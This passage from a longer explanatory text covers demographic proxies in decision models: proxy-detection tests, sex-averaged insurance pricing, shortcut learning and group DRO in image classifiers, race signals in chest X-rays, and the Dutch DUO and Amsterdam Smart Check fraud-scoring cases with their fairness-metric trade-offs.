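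Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a way to measure capacity. Sharma works for the online lender Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the method. The test looks for the value, or range of values, of a feature at which members of the protected group make up the largest share of people. It flags the feature if that share reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

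Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is how many times more common the value must be in the group than among everyone else. If the group is 20 per cent of the population and B is 19, the threshold is 83 per cent. A fixed threshold would treat groups unequally. A threshold of 95 per cent, for example, would require a value to be 614 times more common in a group that makes up 3 per cent of the population, but less than five times more common in a group that makes up 80 per cent.

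The test can find proxies that an ordinary correlation misses. In one simulation, members of the group were concentrated in a narrow range of a feature and made up 91 per cent of the people in that range, but the correlation between the feature and the group was only 0.02. A model flexible enough to single out that range could treat those people differently, and an auditor who checked only correlations would not notice.

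The result depends heavily on B, which each firm chooses. Sharma set B at 3 for census data from California, and at that setting education counted as a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race". About 29 per cent of people without a high-school diploma belonged to that category, compared with 12 per cent of the whole sample, so most people without a diploma did not belong to it.

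The test also examines one feature at a time, so it can miss features that reveal a trait only in combination. A model can also make heavy use of a feature as a proxy even when the feature has little capacity to serve as one. In the car insurance example, full-time work is only 1.9 times as common among men as among women, so it would pass easily even with B at 3, yet £3 of the £5 that the model charges for full-time work comes from sex.

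Sharma suggests changing a flagged feature instead of deleting it. On the census data, the stronger changes kept between 51 and 89 per cent of the accuracy that deletion would have lost.

### Including sex and then averaging over it

To remove the £3, an insurer can use sex when it trains the model but not when it sets anyone's price. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), using the example of predicting which unemployed people will use up their benefits. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues developed a general version for insurers in *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (2022).

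The insurer first estimates m(x, s), the average cost of drivers with features x and sex s. Because sex is in the model, the other features no longer have to stand in for it. The insurer then calculates what each customer would pay as a woman and as a man, and averages the two using the shares of women and men in the whole population:

price(x) = P(woman) × m(x, woman) + P(man) × m(x, man)

An insurer that simply deletes sex ends up with the same formula, but weighted by the shares of women and men *among people with features x*. Those weights bring information about sex back into the price. If half of all drivers are men, averaging with the shares among all drivers gives a price of 2x + 5, and the charge for full-time work returns to £2.

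| Driver | Expected cost | Price with sex deleted | Price with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, part time | £0 | £3.50 | £5 |
| Man, part time | £10 | £3.50 | £5 |
| Woman, full time | £2 | £8.50 | £7 |
| Man, full time | £12 | £8.50 | £7 |

Both methods bring in the same total, but averaging is less accurate. The mean squared error (the average squared difference between price and cost) rises from 22.75 to 25. Averaging narrows the gap between what men and women pay on average from £1.50 to 60p. A gap remains because more men work full time, and full-time work itself costs the insurer more.

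Even a loss of accuracy that looks small could be costly in a competitive market. Part-time workers cost the insurer £3.50 on average and now pay £5, while full-time workers cost £8.50 and pay £7. A rival that only deleted sex could attract the part-time workers by charging them £4, leaving the first insurer to lose £1.50 a month on each remaining customer. Insurers would therefore probably adopt the method only if a regulator required all of them to. In more complicated models, the averaged prices may also fall short of total costs, and Lindholm and colleagues describe ways to correct this.

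The method also requires insurers to collect the trait they must not price by. This is easy for sex, but many insurers do not record customers' race, and customers may not want to disclose it. Lindholm and colleagues later designed a model that can learn from data in which only some customers have disclosed the trait.

The European directive's wording seems compatible with this method. It forbids the use of sex to "result in differences in individuals' premiums", and averaging gives a man and a woman with the same features the same price. Sharma says that American law has not settled whether firms may use protected traits while developing a model. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* raises a deeper objection to methods that try to remove race from the other features. Officials and courts have historically used things like ancestry and birthplace to decide what race a person was, so it may not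 make sense to separate race from its proxies.

### Colorado's test

Colorado tried to turn these ideas into rules with a 2021 law that restricts insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as credit or purchasing records, and of models that rely on it. Insurers break the law if their use of such data correlates with a protected trait and disproportionately harms people with that trait, by more than a reasonable relationship to losses and costs would explain.

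In 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for racial discrimination. Insurers would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then compare approvals and premiums between groups. They would have to look for proxies, by examining which outside data contributed to a gap, only if the gap was statistically significant and reached at least five percentage points in approvals or 5 per cent in premium rates.

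Because the law refers to losses, it could excuse the kind of proxy that the algebra above describes. Full-time workers cost the car insurer £5 more than part-time workers, so charging them £5 more matches its losses exactly, even though £3 of the difference comes from sex. Whether a comparable charge based on race would be allowed depends on what the regulator considers a "reasonable" relationship.

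Estimating race adds errors. Sharma gives the example of an estimate that assigns members of a group a 90 per cent probability of belonging to it and everyone else a 10 per cent probability. If 95 per cent of a set of customers were members, the estimate would put the share at 86 per cent, and a tester could miss a proxy unless they lowered the threshold to compensate.

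## Image classifiers that learn sex and race

An insurer can delete the column that records a customer's sex, but an image classifier's input has no such column. The pixels that show someone's hair or lungs often also reveal the person's sex, age or race. If that information helps to predict the labels, ordinary training will tend to produce a classifier that uses it, even if nobody programmed it to.

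### What training rewards

An image classifier usually gives a probability for each label, such as 90 per cent for "blond". Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, a measure of error, on examples whose labels are known. The most common measure is *log loss*:

loss = −log₂(probability the model gave to the correct label)

A model that gives the correct label a probability of 100 per cent has a log loss of 0. At 50 per cent the loss is 1, and at 25 per cent it is 2. If 80 per cent of a set of photographs that look alike to the model have the label "blond", its average loss on them is lowest, at 0.72, when it gives "blond" a probability of 80 per cent. A probability of 99 per cent would raise the average to 1.34, because the loss on the other 20 per cent of the photographs would be so high. A model that minimises log loss therefore approaches the true probability of the label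 given everything in the input, which is also what Bayes' rule calculates.

Even a perfect model has some loss left if the inputs don't settle the answer. This remainder is the *conditional entropy* of the label Y given the inputs X, written H(Y | X), and *Mutual Information Learned Classifiers* (2022) shows that minimising log loss essentially means learning it. If the inputs also reveal a person's group, A, the lowest possible loss falls to H(Y | X, A). The size of the fall is the *conditional mutual information*:

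I(Y; A | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, A)

The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains mutual information as the average number of yes-or-no questions that knowing one thing saves when you are trying to determine another. Conditional mutual information is the average number that knowing a person's group still saves once you know the other inputs. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the group adds nothing to those inputs. *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) proves that an ideal predictor's expected log loss falls by exactly this amount when it gains a feature, which can be race or sex as well as any other.

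Suppose a hospital wants to detect a disease and sees equal numbers of older and younger patients. In this invented example, 80 per cent of the older patients and 20 per cent of the younger ones have the disease. A mark on the scan correctly indicates whether a patient has it 70 per cent of the time, for ill and healthy patients alike. The scan also shows roughly how old the patient is. The table shows the probability of disease, with a second column for a clearer mark that is right 90 per cent of the time.

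| Patient | Mark 70% reliable | Mark 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Older, mark present | 90% | 97% |
| Older, mark absent | 63% | 31% |
| Younger, mark present | 37% | 69% |
| Younger, mark absent | 10% | 3% |

A model that used only the 70 per cent mark would be right 70 per cent of the time. A model that made the best use of both the mark and age would be right 80 per cent of the time, but its predictions would depend only on age, because an older patient is more likely than not to be ill, and a younger one healthy, whatever the scan shows. This second model would miss every younger patient who has the disease and raise a false alarm for every healthy older one.

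With the 90 per cent mark, the most likely answer always agrees with the mark, so age no longer changes any diagnosis. This happens once the mark is more than 80 per cent reliable, because it is then more reliable than age. Training would still reward the model for learning age, because age makes the probabilities more accurate. It lowers the best possible log loss by 0.24 with the weaker mark and by 0.10 with the stronger one. Age would affect decisions again if the hospital used the help desk's cutoff of 75 per cent, because younger patients with the mark would fall below it.

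### Features that are easy to learn

The formula describes an ideal predictor. A real network learns from a limited number of examples, by small adjustments, and may come to rely on an easily learned feature even when the image contains a better one.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1 and the other half showed a car or a truck. Zeros always appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to predict the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the digits, and swapping the vehicles did not change their answers. Larger networks did the same. In the formula's terms, the digit added no information once the vehicle was known, but it was much easier to learn.

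Hermann, Mobahi and Fel (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, made the easy feature less predictive than the hard one and found that networks still relied too much on the easy one. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, were relatively free of this bias, but it appeared when the researchers added a single hidden layer. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that, for a simple network, an amount of data that is enough to learn the true pattern on its own is no longer enough when an easy shortcut is also present.

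Demographic traits can be among the features that image classifiers learn easily. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) tested networks on photographs of faces in which several traits predicted the label equally well. Ethnicity tended to be an easier shortcut than age.

The preference can change. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) repeated the two-halves experiment with different activation functions, the small formulas that a network applies at each unit, and could steer networks towards either half. *From the Loss Landscape* also finds that networks generally pick up the vehicles if one looks only at their strongest features. More data can help too. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026) argue that a network moves from a simple shortcut to a complex feature once there are enough examples for the better predictions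 to outweigh the extra complexity. But they also identify conditions in which more data hurts, because it lets the network learn complex, unreliable cues.

### Blond men in CelebA

The standard test of these ideas uses CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. The classifier predicts whether the person in each photograph has blond hair. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) gives the number of training photographs in each group.

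| | Blond | Not blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 22,880 | 71,629 | 24% |
| Men | 1,387 | 66,874 | 2% |

Women make up 94 per cent of the blond people in the collection. Most women in it have darker hair, so sex alone cannot justify the answer "blond", but it matters a great deal when the hair is hard to judge. By Bayes' rule, if a woman's hair gives her an 80 per cent probability of having the blond label, the same hair gives a man a probability of only 21 per cent.

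For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network on these photographs. It correctly classified 94.8 per cent of new photographs overall, but only 41.1 per cent of those showing blond men. Fewer than one in a hundred people in the collection are blond men, so a network could misclassify all of them and still score over 99 per cent overall.

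Sagawa and colleagues tried to correct this with *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. They divided the photographs into the four groups in the table and changed what the training minimised. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all photographs, whereas group DRO minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over all settings of the model, the largest of the four groups' average losses

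The training procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses, so their photographs have more influence on the next adjustment. The training photographs must be labeled with each person's sex, but the finished model doesn't take sex as an input.

At first, accuracy on the worst group stayed at 41.1 per cent. The network was large enough to fit its training photographs almost perfectly, including 99.9 per cent of those in the worst group. That left hardly any loss to reduce in any group, so the two objectives favoured the same model. The network had presumably memorised the blond men individually without learning a rule that worked for new ones.

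Group DRO worked only with strong *regularisation*, which means restricting a network so that it cannot fit its training data perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues did this by penalising large weights 1,000 times more heavily than usual, or by stopping after one pass through the photographs. Under such a restriction, a network trained in the ordinary way does poorly on the rare group, because errors there raise the average error least. Group DRO improves accuracy on that group but lowers it somewhat elsewhere.

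| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, heavy penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, heavy penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Ordinary, one pass | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Group DRO, one pass | 91.8% | 88.3% |

After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached 88.9 per cent accuracy on the worst group and 92.9 per cent on average. The best ordinary network scored 47.8 and 94.9 per cent. Because most people are in the other groups, the two-point drop in average accuracy means many more mistakes. In 100,000 photographs with the same mix of people, about 850 would show blond men. Group DRO would get roughly 350 more of them right and make about 2,350 more mistakes on everyone else. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the mistakes do, and mistakes about hair colour do little.

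A simpler method, which shows the network photographs from each group equally often, reached 83.3 per cent accuracy on the worst group with the same average. The test set contains only 180 blond men (*HSFM*, 2026), so the difference between the two methods is about ten photographs and could be chance. The study comparing the two methods found clearer evidence for group DRO on a language task, where equal sampling did worse than ordinary training and group DRO did much better.

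Sagawa and colleagues also tested the case where the developer doesn't know exactly which trait is causing the problem. They replaced sex with whether the person was wearing lipstick, added four unrelated attributes, such as glasses, and formed 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the original four groups was still 78.9 per cent. A stand-in for sex can therefore help make a model rely less on sex.

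### What later methods changed

Later researchers found a correction that takes less computation and also helps to explain what had gone wrong. A network's earlier layers turn a photograph into a list of features, and its last layer weighs these to reach an answer. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposed retraining only the last layer, on a small set of photographs with equal numbers from each group. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, explain the method as relying on the idea that the network has already learned the features that matter well enough in ordinary training. If so, a network that misjudges blond men can detect blond hair but gives too much weight to signs of sex. Le and colleagues examined the method on medical data and agreed that it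 could improve accuracy for the worst-performing group, but the retrained models remained susceptible to misleading correlations.

Much recent work tries to achieve similar results with less information about people's groups. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares methods that need everyone's sex labelled with methods that need those labels only for the smaller set of photographs used to choose a model's settings. The comparison still includes Group DRO, which uses full information and scores 89.3 per cent on the worst group. Researchers now also give the hair-colour test to models never trained for it, such as the general vision-language models in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (2026).

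The exact scores deserve some caution. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports that the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 20 to 84 per cent across CelebA and a similar test with birds, so the 41 per cent figure does not hold in every experiment. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes the hair labels as inconsistent and sometimes wrong, so some of a network's correct answers may be counted as errors.

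### Reading race from X-rays

A person looking at a CelebA photograph can see what the network might be using, but doctors often can't do the same with medical scans. Radiologists had generally assumed that it was almost impossible to tell a patient's race from a scan, but in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to do it.

The researchers measured success by the area under the curve, or AUC. For a model that identifies Black patients, this is the probability that a randomly chosen Black patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. On data from hospitals not used in training, the networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Patients had reported their own race.

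Gichoya and colleagues then looked for an explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Removing the information about bone density barely affected the results. The networks could usually predict race from one ninth of the image, and they did better than chance even on images shrunk to four pixels by four. Race information was spread throughout the scans, so there was no obvious part to cut out to remove it.

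Later work has partly explained this result and found limits to it. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) attributes some of the ability to recognise race to how the images were taken. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex well, but their predictions of race were less accurate, generalised poorly to other institutions, and seemed to rely on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

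Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, so they established capacity, in Tschantz's sense. They didn't show that a network trained to find a disease uses race to do so. That possibility is worrying because networks trained to find disease make different mistakes for different groups. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* points out that patients whom a model wrongly classifies as healthy may get no treatment when they most need it.

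### Corrections that fail at the next hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a connection between the two findings. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five alternatives, including group DRO and adversarial training. In adversarial training, a second network is trained to predict the patient's group from the first network's features, and the first is penalised when the prediction is correct.

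They then measured how accurately each model's features revealed a patient's group, and how much its error rates differed between groups. Models whose features revealed the group more accurately tended to have larger gaps in error rates. For age, the correlation was 0.82 among models that classify X-rays as free of disease or not. Ordinary models for detecting an enlarged heart had miss rates that differed by 20 percentage points between patients under 40 and those over 80.

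In Boston, group DRO and adversarial training could close that gap with little effect on the models' overall ability to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones. But in models that identified healthy X-rays, smaller gaps in error rates came with larger gaps in calibration, how closely the predicted risk matches the actual frequency of disease in each group. A doctor who relies on the predicted risk could then be misled more often about some groups than others.

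The fairness also often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere, for 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic trait. In five of these, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more they had only a weak tendency to be fairer elsewhere. One model trained on Californian X-rays was equally likely to miss disease in men and women there. In Boston, its miss rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men.

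A hospital that buys a model usually can't see how it will perform there before using it. Yang and colleagues asked which measurement in Boston best predicted fairness elsewhere. Choosing models whose features revealed the least about a patient's group worked better than choosing those with the smallest fairness gaps. Adversarial training did best among the six methods. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, one of the researchers advises hospitals to train models on their own data whenever they have enough.

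### Revealing race and using it, again

The correlation that Yang and colleagues found doesn't prove that the models use race. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested this more directly with general-purpose networks that turn an X-ray into a list of features. They removed from the features any information that a weighted sum could use to predict a given characteristic, trained a new classifier on what was left, and measured how much worse it was at finding disease.

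| Characteristic | How well the features reveal it (AUC) | Fall in AUC for disease after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.94 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest characteristic to predict from the networks' features, but the classifiers made little use of it. They relied more on characteristics that were more strongly associated with the disease in question, as expected of models trained only to improve their predictions. Removing race also barely changed the difference in AUC between racial groups, from 0.071 to 0.070. The test is limited because a more flexible model could still predict race from the remaining features, with an AUC of 0.91.

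Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, seem to contradict this. They removed sex, race and age from similar features in much the same way, and the age-related gaps in underdiagnosis shrank. But underdiagnosis is a different measure from AUC, which depends only on how a model ranks the patients within a group. Underdiagnosis also depends on the threshold for classifying a patient as ill. Removing a characteristic could move one group's scores up or down together, which would change its error rates without changing the ranking within it.

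Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that many racial gaps are of this kind. They tested 117 chest X-ray models at two American hospitals and found no statistically significant racial difference in ranking in any of them. At the shared threshold, however, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the typical gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. The tests would have missed moderate differences in ranking, so some could still exist.

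A group with fewer false alarms could also have more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at one hospital, the typical model raised false alarms on 13 per cent of X-rays of Hispanic patients without the disease and 28 per cent of those of white patients. But it also detected only 50 per cent of the disease in Hispanic patients, compared with 70 per cent in white patients. Training the underlying networks on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group did not narrow the gap, and it was about as large when the features came from an untrained network with random settings. The gaps are therefore unlikely to come from racial shortcuts that the networks learned in their original training.

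Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the threshold for each group before retraining a model, though they didn't test that remedy. Setting separate thresholds by race would require the hospital to use a patient's race in deciding whether to flag an X-ray. In hiring, using race that way would normally be direct discrimination. Lotfinia and colleagues also cite an alternative by Lotter, who reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis without needing to know anyone's race, by setting different thresholds for X-rays taken from the front and from the back.

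### Proxies that other evidence can replace

The hair-colour network and the invented hospital with the 70 per cent mark both rely on a demographic proxy, but the same correction would affect them very differently. In CelebA, sex is mostly a *replaceable* proxy. The photograph shows the hair, so sex would add little to a model that made better use of the pixels. In the hospital, age is *irreplaceable* because it carries information about the disease that nothing else in the scan contains. The conditional mutual information in the formula is close to zero for a replaceable proxy and well above zero for an irreplaceable one.

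Suppose the hospital used group DRO on four groups of patients: older and ill, older and healthy, younger and ill, and younger and healthy. Deciding by age is right about everyone in the first and last groups and nobody in the other two. Following the mark is right about 70 per cent of each group, so average accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 70, but accuracy for the younger patients who are ill rises from zero to 70. No method can lift all four groups above 70 per cent without a better scan or another test, because this scan does not contain the information. A model that declared more of the younger patients ill would catch more of the disease among them, but it would also raise more false alarms for the healthy ones.

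This is also why averaging over sex made the car insurer's prices less accurate. Sex gave the insurer information that working hours did not. A black box that records how someone drives can replace sex by supplying the missing information, as a more reliable test did for Phelps's employer.

It can be hard to know which kind of proxy a model uses. A developer who removes the group information and sees accuracy fall may conclude that the proxy was irreplaceable, when the same information could have been extracted from the pixels with a better model or more data. The hair-colour results could have led to this mistake, because sex seemed necessary for the ordinary network's accuracy until researchers trained it differently. Group DRO still lowered average accuracy by two points, which may be partly because sex is informative in photographs with poor light or a doubtful label.

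Medicine also has cases where the information should not be removed. Sex helps cause breast cancer, for example, and Yang and colleagues think a model should rely on sex there as much as its true effect warrants. Race is more difficult because it may predict a disease only through its link to poverty, which can differ between cities and change over time. A model that uses race in place of missing information about poverty may then be more accurate at the hospital where it was trained but less accurate at the next one. Yang and colleagues would let the people who deploy the model decide whether to use race in this way.

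## Fraud scores for Dutch students and welfare applicants

An organisation can end up using a demographic proxy without training a model. From 2012 to 2023 DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a simple scoring table to help decide which students to check for fraud. The table contained nothing about origin, but it rated students with a non-European background as high risk about twice as often as students of Dutch descent. Amsterdam spent years trying to avoid such disparities in a trained model for welfare applications and gave up after a three-month trial.

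### A score based on common sense

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant than those who live at home. The difference is about €2,300 a year, according to *Compensation for students DUO discriminated against*, an article in the university newspaper Cursor. Some students collect the larger grant by registering at an address where they do not live. After a newspaper reported on this in 2009, the government introduced home visits, fines and risk profiles. It also lowered the standard of proof. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* explains that DUO needed only to argue that it was "plausible" that a student did not live at the registered address.

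DUO scored students on their education, their age and how far they lived from their parents. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, give the formula:

risk score = education factor × (points for age and distance + adjustment)

Younger students and those who lived closer to their parents got more points, and the adjustment added up to 30 points for some students over 20. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. The four students in the table are all 21 and live seven kilometres from their parents, so each has 55 points before DUO applies the education factor.

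| Education | Factor | Score | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocational, levels 1–2 | 1.2 | 66 | High |
| Vocational, levels 3–4 | 1.1 | 61 | High |
| Higher professional | 1.0 | 55 | Medium |
| University | 0.8 | 44 | Medium |

Another Dutch fraud model, for childcare benefits, used non-Dutch nationality as a criterion, and the resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. The Dutch government's *Kabinetsreactie onderzoek naar controleproces uitwonendenbeurs* points out that DUO's score never used data on origin or any machine learning. Amnesty International reports that the score's designers relied on their own experience and "common sense".

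### Whom the score and the staff picked out

Holstege and colleagues audited the score without knowing any individual student's background. They ran a clustering program on the education, age and distance of 214,599 students who received the grant in 2014. The program repeatedly split the students to find groups that the score flagged at very different rates. Afterwards, the auditors used totals from the national statistics office that showed how many students with each combination of the three characteristics had a non-European background (they or at least one of their parents had been born outside Europe).

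| Cluster | Students | Flagged as high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mainly higher professional students | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in the third column are unsurprising, because the program formed the clusters from the same characteristics that determined the score. The last column is more important, because it shows that these characteristics also correlated with origin. The 41 per cent figure covers everyone in the cluster, including the half whom the score did not flag. A follow-up study by the foundation Algorithm Audit compared the groups more directly and found that the score labelled students with a non-European background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent.

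DUO's staff then chose whom to visit from the list, which made the disparity much larger. According to Advalvas' *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, they selected students with a migration background for a home visit 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students with low risk scores, the ratio was 1.8.

The staff's instructions, which excluded student houses and people living alone and treated living with a relative as a reason for suspicion, may explain some of this. If students of Dutch descent more often live in student houses, those rules would produce a gap even if every employee applied them without prejudice. The follow-up study found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. But Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes an official inquiry's finding that it was already known in 2010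 that staff mainly selected vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". If staff selected students because of their names, that would be much closer to direct discrimination than anything in the score.

### Was the profile ever shown to be accurate?

DUO's inspectors visited about 22,000 students between 2012 and 2023, and DUO fined or reclaimed money from about 10,000 of them. This 45 per cent rate doesn't show how accurate the profile was, because the visits followed a manual selection as well as a score, and DUO penalised students on weak evidence, sometimes after little more than a few conversations with neighbours. It lost about a quarter of the cases that students took to court. Even if all the penalties had been justified, we would need to know how often inspectors would have found misuse among students chosen at random to judge the profile.

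DUO could have tested whether age, education and distance predicted misuse, because it had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. Ministerie van OCW's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a letter to parliament from the education minister, reports that researchers who studied those samples after the scandal broke concluded that age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only within certain ranges and only for students in higher professional education and at universities.

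This last restriction especially weakens the case for the profile, because the government abolished the grant for new students in higher education in 2015 and DUO eventually checked only vocational students. By then it was ranking them by three criteria, none of which had predicted misuse well in that group.

DUO is therefore a poor example of an organisation that wronged people by acting on accurate statistics. The profile could have been useful in some years for some students, but nobody established that it was. That also decided the legal question, because a neutral rule with unequal effects has to be an appropriate means to its aim, and a criterion that does not predict misuse is not an appropriate way to find it. The technology news site Computable reports that the Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for DUO's criteria. An official answer to the Tweede Kamer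 (2024), the lower house of parliament, also acknowledges that the statistical link between education and misuse was too weak. These findings do not settle whether an accurate profile with the same effect on minorities would have been legal.

### Repaying people who may have cheated

The government apologised in March 2024. That October a court threw out the evidence against one student because DUO had selected the student in a discriminatory way, and the minister expected other courts to do the same. He decided to reverse every fine and repayment demand that the profile had led to since 2012. The reversals would cost just over €47 million and administering them another €14 million, which together make up the €61 million scheme that Holstege and colleagues mention.

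In Ministerie van OCW's letter *Studiefinanciering* (2026), a later minister accepts that the state is also liable for damages. The minister offers €2,000 plus interest to each of the roughly 10,000 students whom DUO penalised, and €500 to each of the 12,000 whom inspectors visited but DUO did not penalise. The expected cost is €80 million, about half of it for administration, and the payments may continue until 2030.

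Some of the money will go to students who really were living with their parents. The minister accepts this because DUO obtained its evidence unlawfully in every case. The government is also paying €500 to students who lost no money to DUO, as compensation for the discriminatory check itself.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam knew about this kind of danger when it developed Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate further. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more errors among those it did investigate, and avoid bias. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a study by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, describes how the city gave outsiders its code and documents and ran their tests on its own data.

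The model gave each application a score based on 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded sex or ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The model was trained on earlier applications, labelled by whether caseworkers had judged them worth investigating, and the city admitted that this judgement was subjective.

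The first version of the model produced these results:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants can complain about the second row. If their applications are in order, they have a 44 per cent chance of being investigated, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. Dutch applicants can complain about the third row. If the model flags them, there is a 40 per cent chance that their applications were in order, compared with 33 per cent for flagged non-Dutch applicants, so the city is investigating Dutch applicants on weaker evidence. Both complaints use correct figures, but the first compares everyone whose application is in order, while the second compares everyone the model flags.

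### Why the error rates cannot all match

The figures imply that caseworkers considered 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones worth investigating. The results per 1,000 applicants in each group were roughly as follows.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 354 | 209 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 243 | 261 |
| In order, flagged | 177 | 137 |
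| In order, not flagged | 226 | 393 |

The *detection rate* is the share of applications worth investigating that the model flags, which is 59 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 44 per cent for Dutch ones. If p is the base rate, the three rates are linked by a formula:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [false discovery rate ÷ (1 − false discovery rate)] × detection rate

The formula starts from the correct flags, whose share of the whole group is p times the detection rate. Multiplying this by the second bracket, the number of wrong flags for each correct one, gives the wrong flags as a share of the group. Dividing by 1 − p expresses them as a share of the people whose applications are in order. For non-Dutch applicants the calculation is 1.48 × 0.5 × 0.59, which gives the 44 per cent in the table.

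Suppose the city had a model that detected 60 per cent of the applications worth investigating in each group, and that a third of its flags in each group were wrong. The first bracket is still 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.89 for Dutch ones, so the false positive rates are 44 and 27 per cent, almost the same gap as in the real model. In a group of a given size, a higher base rate means more correct flags and therefore more wrong ones, and the wrong ones are spread over fewer people whose applications are in order.

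The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores in 2016. If base rates differ between two groups, a model that wrongly flags some people cannot have the same false positive rate, false discovery rate and detection rate for both groups, unless it correctly flags nobody.

Any two of the three measures can still match across the groups. The city could aim for a false positive rate of 20 per cent and a false discovery rate of a third in both groups, which would answer both complaints above. But it would then detect only 27 per cent of the non-Dutch applications worth investigating and 45 per cent of the Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem by describing the measures as a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing one gap always widens another. A model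 that makes fewer mistakes can narrow several gaps at once, though it cannot close all of them while it still flags anyone wrongly.

Amsterdam chose a fourth measure, the *false positive share*, which is the percentage of everyone in the group who were wrongly flagged. It was 17.7 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent for Dutch ones. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and thought the false discovery rate had more to do with efficiency than with harm to vulnerable groups. But equal shares would not have satisfied the non-Dutch applicant. If the share had been 13.7 per cent in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being investigated, compared with 26 per cent for a Dutch one, because a smaller proportion of non-Dutch applicants had applications in order.

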